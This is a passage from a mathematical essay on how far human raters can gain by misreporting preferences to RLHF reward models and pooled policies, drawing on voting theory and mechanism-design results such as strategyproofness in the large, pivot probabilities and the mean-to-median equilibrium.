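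Even this is too pessimistic, because it ignores the fact that an honest report already pulls the policy toward what the rater wants. Let a(y) be her true reward for output y and b(y) the reward she falsely reports. Imagine her report changing gradually from a to b. At each point on the way, her true expected reward grows at the rate

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,b) - \mathrm{Var}(a)}{\beta K} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_a\sigma_b - \sigma_a^2}{\beta K} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_b^2}{4\beta K} \;\le\; \frac{(BL)^2}{4\beta K}$$

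where σ_a and σ_b are the standard deviations of a and b under the policy at that point. A covariance never exceeds the product of the standard deviations. That gives the first inequality. The second holds because σ_aσ_b − σ_a² is largest when σ_a is half of σ_b, and the third because a quantity that stays between −BL and BL has a standard deviation of at most BL. The whole lie therefore gains her at most (BL)²/(4βK), an eighth of the previous bound.

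This bound cannot be improved much. Take the two outputs with features 1 and −1 again, with 40 raters and β = 0.1, and suppose that the reference policy and the honest pooled reward both treat the outputs equally. If a rater whose parameter is 0.5 reports 1, the probability of her preferred output rises from 50% to 56.2%. She prefers that output by 1 unit of reward, so she gains 0.062, just under the bound of 0.0625. A rater whose parameter is 1 cannot gain by exaggerating, because her honest report is already the largest allowed. Raters with moderate preferences have the most to gain.

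| Raters | Top-scoring output | KL policy, from the change in each probability | KL policy, from the total probability moved | KL policy, from the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.0063 |
| 4,000 | 2 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.00063 |

The table gives upper bounds on the gain from one lie, for B = L = 1 and β = 0.1. The two looser bounds for the KL policy hold even when the learner estimates an honest rater's parameter badly, as long as the estimate's norm is at most B, whereas the covariance bound assumes that the estimate is correct.

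All three bounds grow as β shrinks, since the policy then comes closer to picking the top-scoring output. The outcome can again jump abruptly, even with a large β in training, if the developer then always outputs the single most probable response.

A large β also lowers the expected reward, because the policy keeps giving probability to outputs that are worse than the best. Suppose the reference policy has a probability p of producing a response whose pooled reward is within δ of the highest. The KL-regularised policy's expected pooled reward is then below the highest by at most δ + β ln(1/p). (The developer could restrict the reference policy to those responses at a penalty of β ln(1/p), and the best policy does at least as well.) A developer can make both the β ln(1/p) term and the gain from lying vanish by shrinking β more slowly than the pool grows, for example with β = 1/√K. With 10,000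 raters, β is then 0.01 and no lie gains more than 0.0025. If p is 1/1,000, the policy loses at most 0.07 of reward beyond δ. An exactly strategyproof learner with 10,000 raters can't guarantee more than a ten-thousandth of the best attainable average welfare, so allowing even a tiny gain from lying makes a much better guarantee possible.

### What a lie costs everyone else

A liar may gain a lot while average welfare hardly changes. Suppose s of the K raters lie, for whatever reason, and the policy picks the top-scoring output. Let W(y) be the true average welfare from output y, and W′(y) the average that the reports suggest. Since s reports are false, the two differ by at most 2BLs/K for any output. Let y* be the best output and y′ the one the policy picks. Then

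$$W(y') \;\ge\; W'(y') - \frac{2BLs}{K} \;\ge\; W'(y^*) - \frac{2BLs}{K} \;\ge\; W(y^*) - \frac{4BLs}{K}$$

The middle step holds because y′ has the highest reported average. So s liars can lower average welfare by at most 4BLs/K, even if they coordinate. With B = L = 1, one liar among 1,000 raters lowers it by at most 0.004. If a tenth of the raters lie, the bound is 0.4 in a pool of any size.

If the other raters are honest, a single rater who lies in her own interest can do only half as much damage. She can switch the policy only if the others' total preference for the old output is no larger than the preference she can claim for the new one, which is at most 2BL. She gains from the switch, so the total loss is no larger than the others' loss, and the average loss is at most 2BL/K.

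These are bounds on an average, and the losses can fall on one person. In the example where rater 1 gained 1.8 by reporting 1 instead of 0.9, rater 2 lost 1.9, and total welfare fell by only 0.1.

Proposition 3.4 of Kleine Buening and colleagues seems to contradict all this. According to the proposition, a single strategic rater can make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad. Average welfare can fall from at least BL − 2ε to at most ε, for any small positive ε, regardless of the number of raters. If B = L = 1, one strategic rater among 1,000 could then lower average welfare by nearly 1, whereas the bound just derived allows a drop of at most 0.004.

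Their proof uses two outputs and three features. Rater 1's parameter is (0, 1, 0), and each of the other K − 1 raters has the parameter (B/(K − 1), 0, 0). Output a has features (√(L² − 2ε²), 0, 0), so only the others value it. Output b has features (0, ε, √(L² − ε²)). Rater 1 values it slightly, for its second feature, and nobody cares about the large third one. Rater 1 lies by reporting (0, 0, B), as if the third feature were all that mattered to her. With 11 raters, B = L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the rewards are as follows:

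| | Output a | Output b |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's true reward | 0 | 0.01 |
| True reward of each of the ten others | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total when all are honest | **0.9999** | 0.01 |
| Rater 1's reward as she reports it | 0 | 0.99995 |
| Total after her misreport | 0.9999 | **0.99995** |
| True average welfare | 0.091 | 0.0009 |

The lie does switch the policy from a to b. The discrepancy arises because Kleine Buening and colleagues define welfare as the average of the raters' rewards but use the sum in this proof. The sum falls from about BL to ε, so the average falls from about BL/K to ε/K, a loss of about BL/K. This loss is about 0.09BL for 11 raters, well within the bound of 4BL/K, and about 0.001BL for 1,001 raters.

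The proposition correctly states that welfare after the lie is only about ε/(BL) of the best attainable, whether one adds or averages, and that this ratio goes to zero with ε at any K. But the example relies on the other raters having weaker preferences as their number grows. With 1,001 raters, each of the other 1,000 would lose 0.001 units of reward, and under the Bradley-Terry model would pick a over b 50.02% of the time. If their preferences were as strong as B allows, output a would have a total reward of nearly 1,000 and rater 1 could not change the outcome.

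So one dishonest rater can defeat a large group only if its members together care no more than she can claim to care. This could happen on questions that leave most people nearly indifferent. The developer can guard against it by lowering B or by rescaling all reports to the same length. In the table, rescaling would make the totals about 10 for output a and 1 for output b. But rescaling would also overrule a rater who truthfully cared ten times as much as anyone else.

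### Reward models that are not averages

Standard RLHF fits a single model to all K × m comparisons, and a rater influences it only through her m answers. How far she can move it is a question of stability, the branch of learning theory that studies how much a trained model changes when part of its training data changes.

For a linear reward model with a penalty on large weights, her influence again falls as 1/K. Suppose the learner minimises the average Bradley-Terry loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model predicts a reward difference of u in favour of the response she picked, the loss on that comparison is ln(1 + e^(−u)). If she had picked the other response, it would be ln(1 + e^u), which is exactly u more. Since u is linear in θ, each changed answer tilts the objective by a fixed slope. The slope is at most 2L/(Km), because two feature vectors are at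 most 2L apart. Changing all m answers tilts it by at most 2L/K. The penalty makes the objective curve upward at a rate of at least λ in every direction, so the minimum moves by at most 2L/(λK), and no output's reward moves by more than

$$\frac{2L^2}{\lambda K}$$

Reports need no separate bound here, because every answer counts once and the most a rater can do to exaggerate is give the same answer every time. L/λ replaces B in the bound. With L = 1 and λ = 0.01, the bound is 0.05 for 4,000 raters, a hundred times the 0.0005 for an average with B = 1. If the developer reduces the penalty λ as data accumulate, say in proportion to 1/√K, the bound shrinks only as 1/√K.

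This is a special case of a well-known result. *Algorithmic stability and hypothesis complexity* (2017) credits Bousquet and Elisseeff with proving in 2002 that learners with this kind of penalty are uniformly stable, meaning that replacing any one training example changes the loss on any other example by a limited amount. *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (2021) bounds this change by 4G²/(λn), where n is the number of examples and G is the steepest slope of the loss.

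That limit assumes that training reaches the exact minimum. If training stops when the objective is still up to Δ above the minimum, the same work adds a term of √(8G²Δ/λ), which does not depend on n. With a million examples, G = 1 and λ = 0.01, the main term is 0.0004, while stopping one millionth above the minimum adds 0.028. In a large enough pool, unfinished training can therefore leave more room for one rater's influence than the limit for exact minima allows, and recruiting more raters won't remove that extra room.

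A learner can do without the penalty if the comparisons cover all features well. Zhang and colleagues study a KL-regularised policy trained on a pooled Bradley-Terry fit with d features, no feature vector being longer than 1. If the data cover every direction in feature space in proportion to n, changing one label changes any output's probability by a factor of at most e^x, with

$$x = \frac{(2 + 2e^{2B})\,c\,d}{\beta n}$$

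where c is smaller when coverage is better. If a rater changes her m labels one after another, x grows m-fold, and since n = Km, the m cancels and her influence falls as 1/K. The constants are large, however. With B = 1, β = 0.1 and c = 1, x drops to 1 at about 1,700 raters if there are 10 features, and at about 670,000 if there are 4,000. Coverage matters because the few comparisons that involve a rare feature determine its weight, and whoever answers them has a strong pull on it however many people rate other things.

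Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a linear model that is fitted to pooled labels without a penalty and then chooses between pairs of responses with Bradley-Terry odds. They prove that if these pairs come from the same distribution as the training comparisons, everyone's expected reward is the same as if the system settled each choice by drawing a rater at random and copying her label. A rater who supplies 1/K of the labels therefore in effect decides 1/K of the choices. She can gain only by choosing the responses she prefers more consistently than she would if she answered honestly. If she prefers a response by u, honest answers favour it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and she can raise this to 1. Her gain is the average of u/(1 + e^u), divided by K. This is at most 0.28/K, or 0.007 for 40 raters, whatever B, L and the number of features are. The result does not cover a policy that developers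 then train for high reward, because its responses no longer resemble those the raters compared.

Much less is known about deep networks, whose training objectives are not convex. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) calls a stability rate of 1/n unrealistic for preference models of this kind and argues that 1/√n is generally the best one can assume. The slower rate allows a rater with many labels considerably more influence. If K raters give m labels each, and each label can move the model by an amount proportional to 1/√(Km), then one rater's m labels can together move it in proportion to √(m/K). With 4,000 raters and 100 labels each, √(m/K) is 0.16, and it rises if everyone labels more. Under this rate, a developer who wants more data without giving each rater more influence has to recruit more raters instead of giving the existing ones more work.

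Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, also obtain a rate of about 1/√n, but for the later stage, where the developer trains the policy on a reward that is already known. They ask what happens when somebody replaces a prompt, which a rater cannot do. They also find that, for linear rewards and well-covered features, longer training brings the policy closer to a stable optimum, whereas earlier theory suggests that each further step on a non-convex objective can make the result more sensitive to individual examples.

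A developer who wants a firm limit on each rater's influence can keep the network's features fixed and train only a linear layer on top, with a penalty. The bound of 2L²/(λK) then applies to the reward model if training comes close enough to the minimum.

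## When does uncertainty about other raters remove the incentive to lie?

A policy that always picks the top-scoring output can be manipulated by a rater who knows that two outputs are nearly tied, however large the pool. But a rater who sees only her own comparisons has to guess how the others answered, and her lie would usually change nothing. This idea underlies Azevedo and Budish's theorem that an anonymous mechanism, one that ignores who gave which report, is strategyproof in the large (SP-L) if no participant envies another's outcome. In a pool of K raters, the expected gain from a lie is at most C·K^(−1/2+δ) for any δ > 0, where C depends on δ and on the distribution μ of the others' reports.

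### Envy and influence

The proof, in *Appendix to “Strategy-Proofness in the Large”* (Azevedo and Budish, 2018), splits the gain from a lie into two parts. Let μ̂ be the shares of the K participants who end up giving each report. Let u(θ′ | μ̂) be the reward that a particular participant would truly get from the outcome that goes to people who report θ′ when the shares are μ̂. If she reports θ′ instead of her true θ, she gains

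$$\underbrace{\sum_{\hat\mu} \Pr(\hat\mu \mid \theta)\,\big[u(\theta' \mid \hat\mu) - u(\theta \mid \hat\mu)\big]}_{\text{envy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{\hat\mu} \big[\Pr(\hat\mu \mid \theta') - \Pr(\hat\mu \mid \theta)\big]\,u(\theta' \mid \hat\mu)}_{\text{influence}}$$

The envy term measures how much she would prefer the outcome of people who report θ′ to her own, with the shares held fixed. In a pay-as-bid auction, where each winner pays what she bid, someone who bids her true value of 10 envies a winner who bid 6. A larger auction doesn't remove that envy, so the mechanism is not SP-L. In a uniform-price auction both would pay the same price, and the envy term is never positive.

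The influence term measures how much her report changes the likelihood of each set of shares. Because the others' reports are independent draws from μ, the two probabilities have a simple ratio:

$$\frac{\Pr(\hat\mu \mid \theta')}{\Pr(\hat\mu \mid \theta)} = \frac{\hat\mu(\theta')/\mu(\theta')}{\hat\mu(\theta)/\mu(\theta)}$$

Suppose reports A and B each have probability 1/2, and 22 of 40 participants report A. This result is 22/18, or 1.22, times as likely if one participant reports A as it is if she reports B. In a pool of 4,000, an equally unusual result is 2,020 reports of A, and the ratio is only 2,020/1,980, or 1.02. The shares typically differ from μ by an amount proportional to 1/√K, so the ratio's distance from 1, and with it her influence, shrinks at that rate. Larger deviations are too rare to matter, but bounding them introduces the small δ in the exponent.

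In some mechanisms, such as school assignment with random tie-breaking, people envy only those who drew better lottery numbers. These mechanisms are also SP-L, but the bound shrinks more slowly, at nearly 1/K^(1/4).

### One policy for everybody

All raters get the same policy, so u(θ′ | μ̂) and u(θ | μ̂) are equal for any given shares and the envy term is zero. Every anonymous rule that turns reports into one shared policy is therefore SP-L. Azevedo and Budish don't state this result for raters, but it follows from their theorem. It relies on their assumptions that there are finitely many possible reports and that the other raters' reports are independent draws from one distribution with full support.

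The conclusion holds even for absurd rules. Suppose each rater reports A or B, and the developer outputs A if the number of "A" reports is odd and B if it is even. Every rater is then pivotal whatever the others report, because switching her report always switches the output. A rater who prefers A and knows the others' reports can always get A, by lying if necessary, so the rule is not asymptotically strategyproof.

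A rater who doesn't know the others' reports can hardly use this power, because she can't tell which report will produce the output she wants. If each of the other raters reports A with probability p, her choice of report changes the chance of output A by only

$$|1 - 2p|^{K-1}$$

With p = 0.6 and 40 raters, this is less than one in 10²⁶. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, it goes to zero as K grows, so the rule is SP-L. Full support matters here. With p = 0.99 and 40 raters, she can predict the others' count well enough that reporting B raises the chance of output A from 27% to 73%.

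SP-L is a useful test for auctions and school assignment, where some mechanisms give people with different reports different prices or different chances of a place. It distinguishes pay-as-bid auctions from uniform-price ones, and the Boston mechanism from deferred acceptance, the school-assignment procedure that replaced it in some cities. Under the theorem's assumptions, a pooled reward model can fail the test only if it treats raters differently. The test doesn't help a developer choose between a mean, a median and Borda count, because all three pass. The odd-even rule also passes.

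The theorem also gives little idea of how many raters are enough. For large K, the ratio above implies that switching from report θ to θ′ can change the probability of any event by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2\pi K}\left(\frac{1}{\mu(\theta)} + \frac{1}{\mu(\theta')}\right)}$$

Multiplying this by the reward range 2BL bounds the gain from the lie. The bound is weak if any particular report is rare, as it is when raters answer many questions. Suppose all raters answer the same ten comparisons and each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers is equally likely. With 4,000 raters, one rater can change the probability of some events by about 0.28, and it takes about 3.3 million raters to reduce this to 0.01. She could exploit this fully only under a strange rule, such as one that chose the policy by comparing how many raters gave each of two particular sets of answers. For a sensible rule,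 it is more useful to calculate directly how often a single report matters.

### How often is a rater pivotal?

For a majority vote between A and B, Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, give the standard approximation for a rater's chance of being pivotal when the others choose as if by tossing a fair coin:

$$\Pr(\text{pivotal}) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi K}}$$

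If each of the other raters chooses A with a known probability of 0.5, a rater's chance of being pivotal is 0.13 with 40 raters and 0.013 with 4,000. If that probability is 0.55, her chance is 0.10 with 40 raters but about 2 in 100 billion with 4,000. Most raters are unlikely to know the split so precisely. If a rater is uncertain about A's support, and her belief has density f(1/2) at an even split, her chance of being pivotal in a large pool of K raters is about f(1/2)/K. For a rater who thinks A's support is equally likely to be anywhere from 45% to 55%, the density is 10, and the chance is 0.0025 with 4,000 raters.

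In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the 1/√K and 1/K rates on American and European elections. They rejected 1/√K and found the chance of a decisive vote roughly proportional to 1/K. In an election with a million voters, coin-flip voting would typically produce margins of about a tenth of a percentage point, and Gelman and colleagues note that large elections usually have much wider ones. Of about 20,000 contested elections to the US House of Representatives over a century, none ended in a tie and about 500 had margins below 1,000 votes.

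Uncertainty also keeps a rater's chance of being decisive from falling much faster than 1/K, unless the result is a foregone conclusion. Toby Ord, quoted in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), proved this bound for voters, assuming only that the belief about the vote share has a single peak.

Raters can gain by exaggerating when the learner averages their rewards, whereas nobody gains by lying in a two-way majority vote. Suppose B = L = 1, the policy picks the top-scoring output, and a rater who prefers output A to output B by 1 unit reports a preference of 2, the most the bounds allow. Her lie changes the output only if the others' preferences for A over B add up to between −2 and −1, in which case she gains 1 unit. If these preferences are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the probability of this is about 1/√(2πK).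 Her expected gain is 0.063 with 40 raters and 0.0063 with 4,000, whereas the ex post bound for this policy is 2 for any number of raters. If she knows that the others prefer one output by 0.1 on average, her expected gain with 4,000 raters is about 1 in 100 billion.

The way a developer recruits raters can make ties more likely than independent draws would. Suppose a developer balances a panel by recruiting 2,000 people from each side of a dispute, and each person has a 1% chance of voting against her own side. The number of votes for A then varies much less than it would with 4,000 coin tosses, and the chance of an exact tie is 6.3% instead of 1.3%. The gain from a lie still goes to zero as such a panel grows, because Azevedo and Budish extend their definition to groups with different distributions. But a rater who knows that the panel is balanced has reason to think her report is about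 five times as likely to matter.

### Raters who expect others to agree with them

In *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs*, Halpern, Li and Procaccia object that a voter in a large electorate who believes rankings are drawn independently has almost no uncertainty about how common each ranking is. If she thinks each other voter has a particular ranking with probability 1/4, she must be nearly sure that about a quarter of the electorate has it. They also think it is reasonable for people to treat their own opinions as evidence about other people's.

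The Mallows model assumes that there is one correct ranking and that each voter's ranking is a noisy copy of it. Copies that reverse more pairs are less likely. A voter who believes this, and who prefers a to b and b to c, infers that others probably agree. Halpern, Li and Procaccia prove that honesty is then optimal for her under plurality voting, however many voters there are and however strong her preferences. A vote for a is at least as useful as a vote for b in stopping c from winning, because she thinks a is at least as likely as b to be c's close rival.

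Among positional scoring rules, which award points for places in each ranking, only plurality has this property when there are three candidates and enough voters. Borda count, which standard RLHF in effect uses to rank responses, fails with any number of voters. A voter who prefers a to b and b to c, and expects a and b to lead, is tempted to rank b last because she thinks this is unlikely to make c win.

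Borda count is SP-L but fails this test, because the test requires honesty to be exactly optimal and even a small gain from lying violates that. In a Mallows model, the other voters' rankings are independent draws with full support once the correct ranking is fixed, so the theorem applies for each possible correct ranking. The expected gain from burying b therefore goes to zero as the electorate grows.

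### Rules that make honesty exactly optimal

Uncertainty alone can't remove the incentive completely. Leung and colleagues cite a theorem by McLennan about anonymous rules for three or more options that never pick an option if everyone prefers the same other option. If such a rule makes honesty exactly optimal whenever a voter believes the others' preferences are drawn independently, it must be random dictatorship, which picks a randomly chosen voter's favourite. Leung and colleagues show that even a rule that meets a much weaker efficiency condition, with a small probability of error, must be close to random dictatorship.

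They solve this by restricting what voters believe. They call a belief coarse if all its probabilities are multiples of some step, such as 10%, and argue that people think in rough categories. Their modified plurality rule counts first choices, eliminates every option that trails the leader by more than a margin somewhat larger than √K, and recounts the ballots among the remaining options. It repeats this until no more options drop out, then applies ordinary plurality.

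Under the modified rule, the voter who ranks c first and a second, and who expects the others to split evenly between a and b, no longer gains by voting for a. If she votes for c, c drops out in the first round and her ballot then counts for a.

The same reasoning works for any coarse belief. Under such a belief, the expected support for two options is either equal or differs by at least one step. If it is equal, their counts almost certainly stay within the margin. If it differs, a large electorate almost certainly puts their counts further apart than the margin. A single ballot therefore has an exponentially small chance of changing which options remain. The voter expects the remaining options to be equally popular, so she does best to vote for her favourite. To remove the last tiny incentive to lie, Leung and colleagues occasionally run a different rule that strictly punishes lying, a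 technique from Birrell and Pass's *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting* (2011).

The protection requires more voters when beliefs are more precise. With a margin of K^(3/4), the required number grows as 1/(step size)^4. Ignoring constants, this means 10,000 voters for steps of 10% and 100 million for steps of 1%. The rule also needs every voter to rank a fixed list of options, whereas a reward model must score outputs that nobody has ranked.

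Núñez and Pivato, in *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, deter lying with random checks, which they compare to tax audits. With a small probability q, their rule ignores the vote count, draws one of the K voters and two options at random, and picks whichever of the two she ranked higher. If she lied about those options, she gets the one she likes less. Each voter has a q/K chance of being drawn, and she can gain from lying only if the vote is nearly tied. Honesty is therefore optimal in a large enough pool, even as q shrinks to zero, under any belief in which the chance of a near-tie shrinks faster than 1/K. Núñez and Pivato prove versions of this for rankings, for approval voting and, under a slightly stronger condition, for rules that use the strength of preferences.

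Suppose 4,000 raters know that a contest is split 55–45. The chance of a tie is about 2 in 100 billion, while the chance that a given rater is checked, with q = 1/1,000, is 1 in 4 million. The check is about 10,000 times as likely as the tie, so raters have no incentive to lie unless the possible gain is enormous compared with the loss.

If a rater thinks the split could be anywhere from 45–55 to 55–45, the chance of a tie is about 10/K. Even if the developer always ran the check instead of the vote, the chance of her being checked would be only 1/K. Both chances are proportional to 1/K, so recruiting more raters doesn't help. By Ord's bound, the same problem arises for any single-peaked belief under which either side could win.

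Núñez and Pivato also state a condition meant to cover voters who expect an even race. It requires the spread of possible winning margins to grow faster than K, but no belief can satisfy this, because K voters who each give an option between 0 and 1 points can't produce a margin larger than K. Herding can also make near-ties rare. A rater who thinks the others will swing together, to 60–40 in one direction or the other, may have no idea which option will win and still be confident that the result won't be close.

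### Running totals and leaks

If raters answer one after another and can see the totals so far, only the reports still to come are uncertain. Suppose 3,900 of 4,000 raters have voted and the count is tied. A rater among the last 100 then has about an 8% chance of being pivotal, as if the pool had only 100 members. If one option leads by 30 votes instead, her chance is about 0.1%. The last rater knows whether her report will change the outcome, and under the odd-even rule it always will.

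A leak of a few answers is much less serious. *Large Games* (Gradwohl and Kalai, 2021), a review of games with many players, describes a result by Gradwohl and Reingold about players who choose their actions and then observe a random subset of the other players. If the players' types are independent and the subset is not too large, then with high probability a player could gain little by changing her action. This holds for all large games with finitely many actions, even those in which one player can greatly affect another's reward.

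Stronger results, which Gradwohl and Kalai credit mainly to Kalai's earlier work, cover players who learn everything about the others. An equilibrium remains an equilibrium even if the order of play changes, information leaks or players can revise their choices, provided that types are independent and no single player can change another's reward by much. A policy with a KL penalty meets the last condition because one report moves at most BL/(βK) of the probability, but a policy that picks the top-scoring output does not, since one report can switch the output for everyone.

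Hiding the totals is an easy precaution against lying. In *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011) study lies that never leave the voter worse off than honesty and sometimes leave her better off. They show that under many common voting rules, a voter who knows nothing about the other votes has no such lie. If only a small part of the others' preferences is unknown, such lies may exist, but finding one is computationally hard in the worst case for many rules. The protection is limited because a lie that sometimes backfires can still benefit the voter on average.

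Public totals also let one rater change what the others report. *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (Yaish, Abramova and Böhme, 2024) models a contest in which one third of the voters support each candidate and the remaining third vote for whoever is ahead when they arrive. If these followers never vote in the first round, the committed voters do best by voting early to sway them. The paper bases the followers on evidence from real votes. In French presidential elections between 1981 and 2012, voters were more likely to choose the expected winner if exit polls were already available, and in a study of more than 1.3 million polls on the scheduling site Doodle, early voters had more influence on the result than late ones.

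The bounds on one rater's influence, even those that hold ex post, assume that the other reports stay the same when she changes hers. If her early report leads 1% of 4,000 raters to change their answers in the same direction, 41 reports change, counting her own, and the limit on how far she can move the pooled reward is 41 times as high.

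## What if many raters misreport at once?

A large group of raters with the same reason to exaggerate can all do so without seeing one another's answers. Suppose a developer asks raters how cautious a model should be, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets its caution to the mean of their scores. 60% of the raters want 0.2 and 40% want 1. If everyone answers honestly, the mean is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.52.

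A rater who wants 0.2 finds the mean of 0.52 too cautious. If she reports 0 instead of 0.2, the mean of 1,000 reports falls by 0.0002, which brings it closer to what she wants. The other 599 raters in her group have the same reason to report 0, and if all 600 do, the mean falls to 0.40. That is still above 0.2, so none of them wants to raise her report. The other 400 want more caution than 0.40 but already report the highest score on the scale. No rater can gain by changing only her own report, so this is a Nash equilibrium. With the same 60/40 split, the equilibrium mean is 0.40 whether there are ten raters or ten million.

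Yet the mean passes the strictest of the approximate tests. One report can't move it by more than 1/K, so if a rater's reward falls one for one as the outcome moves away from the one she wants, no lie gains her more than 1/K, whatever the others report. The rule is therefore asymptotically strategyproof. But that guarantee only compares a rater's lie with her own honest answer while the other reports stay fixed, not with the outcome if everybody were honest. In the equilibrium, each of the 600 is better off by 0.12 than if all had been honest, and her own lie accounts for only 0.0002 of that.

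Whether 0.40 is worse than 0.52 depends on how reward falls with distance from what each person wants. If reward falls one for one with distance, 600 people gain 0.12 each and 400 lose 0.12 each, so the total rises. If reward falls with the square of the distance, the honest mean of 0.52 gives the highest average reward, and moving to 0.40 lowers that average by 0.014.

When all raters exaggerate, the harm to a trained policy can be clearer. Suppose again that the two outputs have features 1 and −1, and that B = L = 1. Suppose also that 70% of raters have the parameter 0.2, a mild preference for the first output, and 30% have −0.9, a strong preference for the second. The average parameter is −0.13, so the second output gives higher average welfare. A KL-regularised policy with β = 0.1, whose reference policy treats the outputs equally, produces the first output only 7% of the time.

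With two outputs, a rater always makes her preferred one more likely by reporting the most extreme parameter that B allows, here 1 or −1. If every rater does this, the average parameter becomes 0.4 and the policy produces the first output 99.97% of the time. With 4,000 raters, no rater gains more than 0.00063 from her own misreport.

The average has become a majority vote. The developer estimated a separate parameter for each rater to learn how strongly people feel, and exaggeration removes that information. In the college-advice chatbot example, the Pell Grant information would lose, as it does under Borda count. The bound of 4BLs/K on the welfare that s liars can destroy helps little here, because it doesn't shrink as K grows when s is a fixed share of K.

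### How the mean turns into a median

The equilibrium of the mean has a tidy theory, which Renault and Trannoy (2011) set out in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*. They assume single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one favourite score and likes others less the further they lie from it on either side. Let b be a rater's favourite and let S be the sum of the other raters' reports divided by K. Her best report x is

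$$x = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } b < S \\ K(b - S) & \text{if } 0 \le b - S \le 1/K \\ 1 & \text{if } b - S > 1/K \end{cases}$$

In the middle case, she can set the outcome to exactly her favourite. That case covers a window only 1/K wide, so in a large pool nearly everyone reports 0 or 1. (French firms may divide a training tax among several schools, but Renault and Trannoy observe that they typically give it all to one.)

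The unique equilibrium outcome is the median of 2K − 1 numbers: the K raters' true favourites and the fractions 1/K, 2/K, …, (K − 1)/K. For 1,000 caution raters, this is the 1,000th smallest of 1,999 numbers. The 600 favourites at 0.2 and the 400 fractions from 0.001 to 0.400 are the 1,000 smallest, so the median is 0.400.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that medians of this kind, with K − 1 fixed numbers added to the favourites, are the only anonymous, efficient and strategyproof rules that depend on favourites alone. A developer could therefore ask for favourites, compute this extended median, and get 0.40 from honest raters. If the developer takes the mean instead, strategic raters lie and the result is the same 0.40.

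For a large pool in which favourites follow a continuous distribution, Renault and Trannoy show that the outcome approaches the score y* that solves

$$y^* = 1 - F(y^*)$$

where F(y) is the share of raters whose favourite is at most y. In other words, a share y* of the raters want more than y*, and they all report 1. If favourites are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the solution is 0.5, which is also the honest mean. Nearly everybody lies in that case, and the lies cancel out.

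In earlier work, Renault and Trannoy found that a large pool converges to the same point even when each person knows only her own favourite. Uncertainty protects a policy that picks the top-scoring output because a single lie rarely changes the result. Under the mean, every lie changes the result a little, and a rater only has to guess whether it will end up above or below what she wants.

How far can the equilibrium stray from the honest mean μ? Let H(y) be the share of raters who want more than y. The honest mean equals the area under H, which falls from 1 to 0 and passes through the height y* at the point y*. To the left of that point H is at least y*, so the area is at least y*². It is also at most 1 on the left and at most y* on the right, so the area is at most y* + y*(1 − y*). Rearranging gives

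$$1 - \sqrt{1-\mu} \;\le\; y^* \;\le\; \sqrt{\mu}$$

With an honest mean of 0.5, the outcome lies between 0.29 and 0.71, while the ordinary median could be anywhere from 0 to 1. In the caution example, the median is 0.2, much further from the honest mean of 0.52 than the equilibrium outcome of 0.40. Renault and Trannoy find that the mean has a narrower range than the median whenever μ is between 1/4 and 3/4, although the median can still come closer in particular cases.

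Near the ends of the scale, the distortion can be large relative to μ. Suppose 30% of raters want a score of 0.3 and 70% want 0. The honest mean is 0.09, but if the 30% all report 1, the mean rises to exactly the 0.3 they want. The others already report 0, so they can't lower it. Only raters with moderate wishes have room to exaggerate, which is why Renault and Trannoy suggest limiting the range of permitted votes when the average taste is close to one end.

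### Why tiny gains can produce large lies

By one standard, the mean is the best rule. Peters, Ehlers and Storcken (2004), in *Threshold Strategy-Proofness*, consider votes over a multidimensional space, where a small change in the outcome makes only a small difference to anyone's utility. They call a rule threshold strategy-proof if, once there are enough voters, no voter can gain more than a limited amount by voting for something other than her favourite. They prove that an anonymous rule has this property exactly when each voter's influence on the outcome goes to zero as the number of voters grows.

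The equivalence depends on allowing a wide variety of preferences. If preferences are single-peaked on one scale and the rule picks the median report, nobody can gain by lying, even though one report can sometimes move the median a long way.

Peters and colleagues also prove that, with at least five voters, the mean is the only anonymous rule that both meets a lower bound on the number of voters needed for such protection and picks an option whenever everybody votes for it. A simple argument for the 0-to-1 scale suggests why. If everybody first reports 0 and then switches to 1 one at a time, the outcome must move from 0 to 1 in K steps, so at least one step must be 1/K or more. Under the mean, every step is exactly 1/K. The mean therefore spreads influence most evenly, but it is also the rule under which all 600 of the less cautious raters lie.

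They do so because the size of the gain doesn't affect which report is best. Dividing a reward curve by K makes it flatter but leaves its peak in the same place.

A larger pool can even lead a rater to misreport by more. Suppose there are two raters, and one wants the mean to be 0.6 while the other reports 1. The first does best to report 0.2, because anything lower would pull the mean below 0.6. In a large pool, she can't pull the mean that far by herself, so she does best to give the lowest report the scale allows.

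### What if lying has a cost?

All this assumes that raters lose nothing by lying. Suppose that any lie carries a fixed penalty c, in effort or conscience, measured in units of reward. In the caution example, a lie gains a rater at most 0.2/K, so with c = 0.001 lying is worthwhile only in a pool of fewer than 200 raters. A pool of 100 raters ends up at 0.40, while in a pool of 1,000 the raters report honestly and the result is 0.52.

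If a learner is ε-strategyproof with ε below c, each rater does best by reporting honestly whatever the others do, so raters have no reason to lie together either. Núñez and Pivato credit Carroll with the underlying argument. He measures a voting rule by the largest expected gain from misreporting and reasons that most voters will be sincere if this gain is small enough.

A weaker preference for honesty would not be enough. Núñez and Pivato also describe Dutta and Sen's notion of a partially honest person, who strictly prefers to tell the truth unless a lie would get her a better outcome. She would still lie under the mean, because lying improves her outcome by 0.0002.

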